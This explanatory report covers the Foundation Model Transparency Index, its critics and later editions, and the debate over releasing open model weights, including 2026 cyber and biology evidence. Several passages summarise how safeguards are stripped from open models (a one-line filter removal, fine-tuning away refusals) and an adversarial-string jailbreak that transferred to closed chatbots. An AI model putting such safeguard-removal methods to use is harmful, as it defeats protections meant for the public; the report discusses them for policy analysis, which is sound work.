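Open developers also led on the downstream indicators, by 49% to 43%. This is more surprising, because a company that runs its model on its own servers can see how customers use it, while a developer that releases weights usually cannot. The closed developers presumably had far more of this information but did not publish it. But the lead is small, and without Amazon the closed developers' average rises to 47%. The sample also includes only three open developers, so the safest conclusion is that seeing more of how people used their models had not made closed developers more transparent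 about it.

### What the companies said in public

Few companies commented publicly. Amazon spokesperson Nathan Strauss said that Titan Text was still in private preview and that it was premature to judge its transparency, according to Axios' *AI developers are failing on transparency, new index shows* (2023). Meta declined to comment and OpenAI did not respond.

Amazon was right about some of the indicators, since two of them concern what users see on screen and Titan Text had no public interface for the team to check. But Amazon could have described the training data, labor and computing used to build the model before releasing it, and the company scored zero on all 32 upstream indicators.

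### The critique from open-model researchers

The most detailed criticism came from people who wanted more openness. On October 26, Nathan Lambert, SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron published a long critique on the blog of EleutherAI, the research group that released The Pile, one of the hubs in Ecosystem Graphs. An early version is still available in Lambert's newsletter (Lambert (2023), in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*). The critics disclosed that they had worked on BLOOMZ or belonged to institutions that had. On the Index's team, Bommasani and Shayne Longpre had also contributed to BLOOM, the model that BLOOMZ is based on, and Liang had co-founded Together AI, which later donated computing for HELM Lite.

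The critics' main objection was that the Index really measures how well a company documents a commercial product. They counted more than ten indicators that make no sense for a free research model. For example, a company that runs a paid service can count its users and let banned customers appeal, but nobody can do either for a model that people download and run on their own computers.

CRFM told the critics that it would give points to a developer that said it did not store or sell user data. The critics replied that researchers could not be expected to deny in advance everything someone might later accuse them of. In the Index, a developer that says nothing gets zero even when the answer is obvious, but Ecosystem Graphs had handled such cases better with its "None" label.

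The critics rescored BLOOMZ at 85 instead of 53. Some of their corrections were factual. For example, the Index gave BLOOMZ no point for naming the owner of the computers that trained it, but the BLOOMZ paper names the owner and the model's documentation links to that paper. The Index's rules accept linked documents, so this looks like a plain mistake. Other corrections depend on judgment, such as whether BLOOMZ's license adequately describes who may use it. The critics also had ties to the project, so 85 is probably near the top of the plausible range.

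They also objected that GPT-4 had earned half the points for "methods" and "model basics", although OpenAI had openly withheld most such details. They argued that GPT-4 deserved zero from a researcher's point of view. It received three points for model basics because OpenAI stated its inputs (text and images), stated its output (text), and had a central document about the model. These disclosures are true, but a researcher learns almost nothing from them. The two points for methods were for describing the stages of training and their aims. Under yes-or-no scoring, a vague description can earn as much as a complete one.

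### How much open weights count

The early version of the critique wrongly said that the Index did not reward developers for releasing weights. One indicator, "full external model access", does. The critics corrected the passage and said they regretted the oversight. They also removed a claim that BLOOMZ had lost points for not disclosing its data workers' wages and locations, when it had earned both points. The corrected version still says that the Index's paper left out how much the companies' objections had changed the scores, although the paper gives the average change.

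CRFM replied that open weights help a developer on six indicators: full access, the access procedure, the ability to query the model, version numbers, a log of changes, and a policy for retiring old versions. The critics found that GPT-4, whose weights are secret, had earned five of the six. Releasing weights therefore gained a developer only one point that GPT-4 lacked. The critics added two points for access to the training data and concluded that the most basic forms of openness were worth 3 points out of 100.

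The critics are right about the arithmetic, and Bommasani and colleagues had acknowledged that the Index might undervalue the release of model weights, data and code. How much those should count depends on the reader's needs. A researcher who wants to reproduce a model needs them more than anything else on the list, but they are of little use to a customer whose account a company has suspended. A single total combines these different needs, so the domain scores are more informative.

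### Gaming the score

The critics also expected companies to aim for a high score without changing how they behave. They called the Index "mostly pay-to-win", because a large company can hire people to write a document for every indicator and a small research group cannot. They thought some indicators could do harm. One gives a point for disclosing a way to detect the model's output, but no reliable method existed for text, so developers might present a bad detector as a good one.

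Bommasani and colleagues had already warned in 2023 that companies might game the Index. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, adds that companies with more lawyers and documentation staff are likely to score better, a limitation it calls "Uneven costs". This is close to the critics' complaint, although the article does not list the critique among its references. The overall scores are unchanged, including BLOOMZ's 53.

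### The 2024 and 2025 editions

CRFM and its partners have repeated the exercise twice, with different methods:

| Edition | Developers | Indicators | Source of the information | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Original 100 | Public documents found by the team | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Original 100 | Reports from the companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Revised 100 | Reports from 7 companies, the team's research on 6 | 41 | 95 |

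For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the team asked companies to submit reports, which could include previously unpublished information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) says that companies disclosed something new on an average of 16.6 indicators in these reports. If each of those earned a point, the average score without them would have been about 41, so most of the rise from 37 came from asking the companies directly. Some of the new facts were substantial, such as how much computing power a company had used for training. Others were simply statements that a company had not used human labor to create its data.

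Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the third edition on December 9, 2025. The team had made the indicators stricter and added questions about newer practices, such as training on synthetic data. In 2023, a model's input type, output type, components, size and architecture were worth a point each. The new edition combined them into a single indicator, and OpenAI, Google and Amazon were among six companies that did not earn the point, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). This change partly answers the objection about GPT-4's easy points.

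The 2025 edition asked harder questions and scored a different group of companies, so the drop in the average from 58 to 41 does not show that companies disclosed 17 points less than before. All 14 developers in the 2024 edition had volunteered reports. In 2025 only 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to do so, down from 74%, and the team scored six others anyway. Four companies were new to the Index: DeepSeek with 32 points, Alibaba with 26, and xAI and Midjourney with 14 each. Without them the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop.

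Some companies became more secretive in 2025. AI21 Labs had disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024, but not in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral, which had written reports in 2024, did not submit one.

The ranking also changed a great deal among the six companies that have appeared in all three editions. Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to the bottom two places in 2025. Meta lost 29 points between the 2024 and 2025 editions, and OpenAI lost 14. AI21 Labs rose from 25 points in 2023 to 66 in 2025. Comparing companies within one edition is safer than comparing averages across editions, because every company in an edition faces the same questions, but companies that write their own reports still have an advantage.

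IBM came first in 2025 with 95 points, followed by Writer and AI21 Labs. These results only partly support the "pay-to-win" prediction. Wan and colleagues found that scores depended heavily on how much effort companies put in, as the critics had expected. But Google, Amazon and Meta all finished well behind AI21 Labs, a startup, even though they can easily afford staff to write documentation. This seems to be due more to unwillingness than to a lack of staff.

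The newer results also qualify the 2023 finding about openness, since they show that a developer can release its weights and disclose little about how it made them. The five developers with open weights still scored higher on average than the eight closed ones. But of those five, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are much more influential, averaged 30.

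*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2026) appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. CRFM does not appear to have released a 2026 edition by early December of that year.

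## CRFM's position on open and closed models

Before CRFM scored companies on disclosure, it had joined the debate over whether they should release model weights. In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) proposed a review board of developers and outsiders that would advise on researchers' requests for access to particular models and leave the final decision to the developer. They wanted access to widen in stages, with safety checks between them. They warned that even if releasing every model publicly was acceptable in 2022, it might not be in the future.

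### Scoring developers against the draft EU AI Act

On June 14, 2023, the European Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act, which included duties for developers of foundation models. A day later, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) published scores for ten developers in *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* They found 22 relevant requirements in the draft and chose the 12 they could check from public information: three on data, two on computing, four on the model and three on its deployment. Each requirement was worth 0 to 4 points, for a maximum of 48.

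BigScience's BLOOM came first with 36 points and EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX second with 29, according to The Decoder. Both models are open. Techzine's *Research* lists 27 for Google's PaLM 2, 25 for GPT-4 and 21 for Meta's LLaMA. Anthropic got 7 and the German company Aleph Alpha got 5, the lowest score.

Open and closed developers lost points on different requirements. EleutherAI earned 19 of the 20 points for data and computing, but 10 of the other 28. PaLM 2 earned 11 of the 12 points for deployment, but 16 of the other 36. Almost all developers scored poorly on copyright, energy use, testing and risk reduction. Kevin Klyman told Axios (*Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds*, 2023) that risk reduction concerned him most, because developers often did not disclose how well their safety measures worked.

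The scores depend on the team's reading of the draft, which did not specify how regulators would judge compliance. The team also left out some of the most demanding requirements because outsiders could not check them, so full compliance would have been harder than the scores imply.

Bommasani and colleagues thought that developers could feasibly comply. Taking the better of OpenAI's and BLOOM's marks on each requirement gives 42 points. This supports their view better for closed developers than for open ones, because a closed developer can publish facts about its data and still control how people use its model, while an open developer has already given up most of that control. In June the team nevertheless suggested stricter deployment requirements for organizations that bring models to market. Six months later, several of the same researchers warned that such duties could burden open developers.

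### The December 2023 brief

Stanford HAI published the brief *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) on December 13, 2023. It drew on a workshop that Princeton and Stanford researchers had held in September. Its ten authors included Liang, CRFM's director, but the brief carries a notice that the views are the authors' own, so it is evidence of what leading CRFM researchers thought about open weights, not of official Stanford policy.

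The institutions' own statements were mostly about transparency and public research. Stanford HAI (2023) published a June submission to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, that recommended monitoring the AI supply chain, funding public evaluations and encouraging research on guardrails for open models. Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024) calls the Act a key policy priority and says the center engaged extensively with EU legislators.

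The brief's authors claimed three benefits for open models:

- **Competition and the distribution of power.** Small businesses can choose among cheaper models, and users can decide for themselves which uses are acceptable.
- **Innovation.** Researchers need weights for some work on security, efficiency and how models function internally.
- **Scrutiny.** Outsiders can examine an open model more deeply, and open developers had scored higher on the Index.

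To show how large the benefits might be, they cited a European Commission estimate that about €1 billion invested in open-source software had added €65–95 billion to the European economy. But they noted that open models differ from open-source software, so this is only an analogy. In a 2024 follow-up paper, many of the same researchers acknowledged that the economic benefits of open models were largely undocumented.

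They then turned to marginal risk, the harm that releasing a model adds beyond what existing tools, such as web search or closed models, already allow. They considered six kinds of misuse:

| Misuse | The authors' reading in 2023 | Where they suggested acting |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | Spreading it is harder than writing it | Online platforms |
| Biological weapons | The information was already public, and an attacker would still need laboratory skill and equipment | Screening of customers who order biological sequences |
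| Cyberattacks | Models help defenders too | Tools for finding security flaws |
| Targeted phishing emails | The attached malware does the damage, not the text | Email filters, browsers and operating systems |
| Voice-cloning scams | Real cases existed, but it was unclear whether they worked better than ordinary scams | No specific point |
| Sexual images made without consent, and images of child abuse | Open image models made these much easier to produce | Possibly the platforms that host models and images |

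The last row is the exception, since harm from open models was already well documented. The paper pointed out that a license requirement for models trained with enormous computing power would not cover the image models responsible, which take far less to train.

The brief concluded that evidence of marginal risk was limited for most kinds of misuse, but that this did not make the risk zero. It did not apply the same standard to the benefits, and did not measure how much competition or research open weights add beyond cheap access to closed models.

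### Rules that could fall harder on open developers

Bommasani and colleagues were also concerned about laws that don't mention openness. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed a framework under which developers might be liable for harm done with their models. An open developer could then be sued over a version that a stranger had altered to remove its safeguards, whereas a closed developer can block a customer who misuses its service.

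Watermarking raises a similar problem, because an open developer cannot force users to keep a watermark that a closed developer could apply on its own servers. Governments in the United States, China and elsewhere were promoting ways to mark AI-generated content, but the existing methods for text did not survive changes to the model. The Alpaca team had conceded a similar weakness in its own watermark.

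A third problem was that companies that disclosed their training data were easier to sue than companies that trained on the same data but kept it secret. Stability AI, for example, faced lawsuits over its use of LAION's public image datasets. The authors thought that compulsory disclosure might help in some cases, because it would remove the advantage of hiding the data.

These arguments show that a rule with the same terms for open and closed developers can burden one group more than the other, but they don't show that such a rule is wrong. If open developers have less control over dangerous uses, a law aimed at those uses will burden them more, and whether that is fair depends on how large the danger is.

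### The marginal-risk test, step by step

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea of marginal risk into a six-step procedure. The 25 authors came from universities, nonprofits and companies, including the open developers Meta and Hugging Face. Two of them had also co-written the critique of BLOOMZ's score. Here are the steps, applied to the use of AI to find security flaws in software:

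1. **Identify the threat.** The attackers could be individuals, small groups or states, and they would use a model to search code for flaws automatically.
2. **Describe the risk without open models.** Attackers need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. Attackers also had automated tools already, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks.
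3. **Describe the existing defenses.** Defenders can run the same tools and fix what they find. They also protect systems in layers, so that one flaw does not expose everything, and pay outsiders to report problems.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** The authors knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded at this with an open model. They gave ChatGPT and Llama 2 the same piece of flawed code, and both spotted the problem. OpenAI can monitor ChatGPT, but an attacker's request to find flaws may look just like a programmer's.
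5. **Ask how easily society could defend itself.** Language models had extended the reach of a widely used fuzzing tool, and Google was using them to explain what malware does. Defenders also have better access to their own systems.
6. **State the assumptions.** The authors assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defense.

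They concluded that the marginal risk was low at the time, but they found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images made without consent. Photoshop had long allowed such forgeries, but people could now tune an open model to depict a particular person and share it with others who had no skill. The models could run on a phone or laptop, so it was too late to stop them spreading. The researchers recommended action against the tuned versions and the images instead.

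They also checked seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse, and found that six had not completed all the steps. Those six could not establish a marginal risk by themselves, though this did not mean they were wrong.

The test's result depends heavily on the baseline. If an analyst compares each new model with those already released, every release may add only a little risk while the total grows large. Kapoor and colleagues allow for several baselines but do not say which should be decisive. They acknowledge that the test does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

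### The case against open release

One of the seven studies was *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), which the Centre for the Governance of AI led and published that September. Seger and colleagues agreed that openness had brought large net benefits for most software and AI so far, but they were concerned that models likely to appear soon might help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure.

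They argued that a developer cannot undo the release of an open model. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can restrict it for everyone, but copies of an open model remain on other people's computers, and the developer cannot make those people install a safer version. Users often have a reason to refuse, because a safety update to a model tends to remove abilities, whereas an ordinary software update usually protects the person who installs it.

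Users can also remove the safeguards. Seger and colleagues reported that deleting a single line of code disabled Stable Diffusion's safety filter. Further training can undo a language model's refusals or add dangerous knowledge, and nobody has to approve the training data. Such training costs far less than building a model. Seger and colleagues estimated that Llama 2's largest version cost $1.7–3.4 million to train, but that anyone could rent the chips to run it for about $4 an hour.

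Seger and colleagues expected the usual advantage of open-source software, that many people find and fix its flaws, to be weaker for AI. Programmers can often fix a software flaw completely and send out the fix automatically. But researchers understand little of how large models work internally, so they may not find the cause of a dangerous behavior, and their fixes are often partial. Seger and colleagues called their conclusion that open models would favor attackers tentative, because the balance between attackers and defenders varies by model and use.

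Irreversibility is more serious because developers have sometimes discovered what a model can do only after releasing it. If they wait for proof of serious harm, it may come from a model they can no longer withdraw. Seger and colleagues therefore wanted thorough risk assessments before release, including tests of what a model could do after hostile retraining. For the riskiest models, they preferred gradual release and special access for researchers and auditors, with governments enforcing safety measures where necessary.

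### The reply, and the common ground

Kapoor and colleagues replied that Seger's group had not shown how much openness adds to the risk of cyberattacks. The group's passages on malware did not identify particular attackers or compare open models with web search or with closed models whose safeguards had failed. This is a fair criticism of those passages as evidence about 2023, but it is less effective against the group's main argument, which was about future models and what to do before the evidence is available.

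The researchers on the open side also stressed that closed models are not safe by default. Both sides cite an experiment in which researchers used open models to find strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests. The strings also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude. The brief cited this as evidence that closed models' safeguards are weak, while Seger and colleagues took it as evidence that releasing one model can expose the weaknesses of others. Both readings are correct, and closed models are an awkward baseline because part of their weakness may result from open release.

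The two sides agreed on most of the facts. Both accepted that release is irreversible, that users can remove safeguards, and that developers have many options between secrecy and full openness. Neither thought evidence from 2023 showed the most extreme harms. They disagreed about who should carry the burden of proof. The brief called for better evidence of marginal risk before governments restricted open models, while Seger and colleagues wanted developers to establish that a highly capable model was safe enough before releasing it.

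Liang and Bommasani were closer to the second view in 2022, when they wrote that decisions should take account of what could exist in the future. They did not retract this in 2023, but their emphasis moved from caution about future models to the downsides of restricting current ones. Bommasani, Kapoor and their eight co-authors on the brief later published a peer-reviewed article with the same title, *Considerations for governing open foundation models*, which AcaWiki dates to October 11, 2024. They again treated the method of release as central to the debate over regulation.

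### Cyberattacks in 2026

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. It attributed the rise to widely available attack software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as quoted in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The resellers provide access to companies' models without permission. The NCSC added that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness and that the tools gave them no capability a typical attacker lacked.

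The NCSC, a government agency, now says that attackers are using open models in real incidents. This fills part of the gap that Kapoor and colleagues found at step four, where they knew of no successful malicious use. The NCSC also said that AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, so the absence of new capabilities does not make the marginal risk zero. An attacker who can try the same methods on many more targets will probably do more harm.

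The report does not show how much of that harm comes from open release, because the NCSC mentioned open models and illegal resellers together and gave no figures for either. Without open models, some attackers might have bought stolen access to closed ones. Seger and colleagues would emphasize that nobody can recall released weights, whereas a company can close a reseller's accounts once it finds them.

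The NCSC's findings are also relevant to the assumptions at step six. Three weeks earlier, its chief executive, Richard Horne, had said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The maintainers of the Linux operating system had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month, and experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. This supports the prediction that AI would help defenders. But the November 24 report stressed the danger to organizations that neglect basic security. A fix protects only those who install it, so the weakest assumption seems to have been that defenders would invest enough in using the tools available to them.

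By December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* described a larger change, warning that progress in the most advanced models had altered the risk for all organizations. This casts doubt on the assumption that better models would leave the balance much as it was, although the warning concerns advanced models generally, not open ones in particular.

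### Biology trials in 2026

The brief argued that biological information was already public and that laboratory work was the harder obstacle. Two studies from February 2026 tested these points separately.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered questions and wrote code on computers, one group with language models and the other with ordinary internet access. The models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17% after statistical adjustment, but made no clear difference on one test that required long answers about viruses. The accuracy gain weakens the argument that models add little because the information is already online, since the comparison group could search the internet too. Finding and applying public information also takes skill, and the models supplied some of it.

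In the laboratory, by contrast, AI help made no significant difference to whether novices completed a core set of tasks. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models available in mid-2025. The two groups had similarly little experience, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 on a 30-point scale. This result supports the brief's point that practical skill is a separate barrier, and is stronger evidence than either side had in 2023.

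However, a result without statistical significance does not rule out a modest benefit, and it is weak evidence about people with laboratory training or about later models. Both trials also compared people with and without AI, not open models with closed ones, so neither measured the marginal risk of releasing weights. Researchers would have to measure that risk by comparing a closed model that has its safeguards in place with an open model retrained to remove its safeguards.
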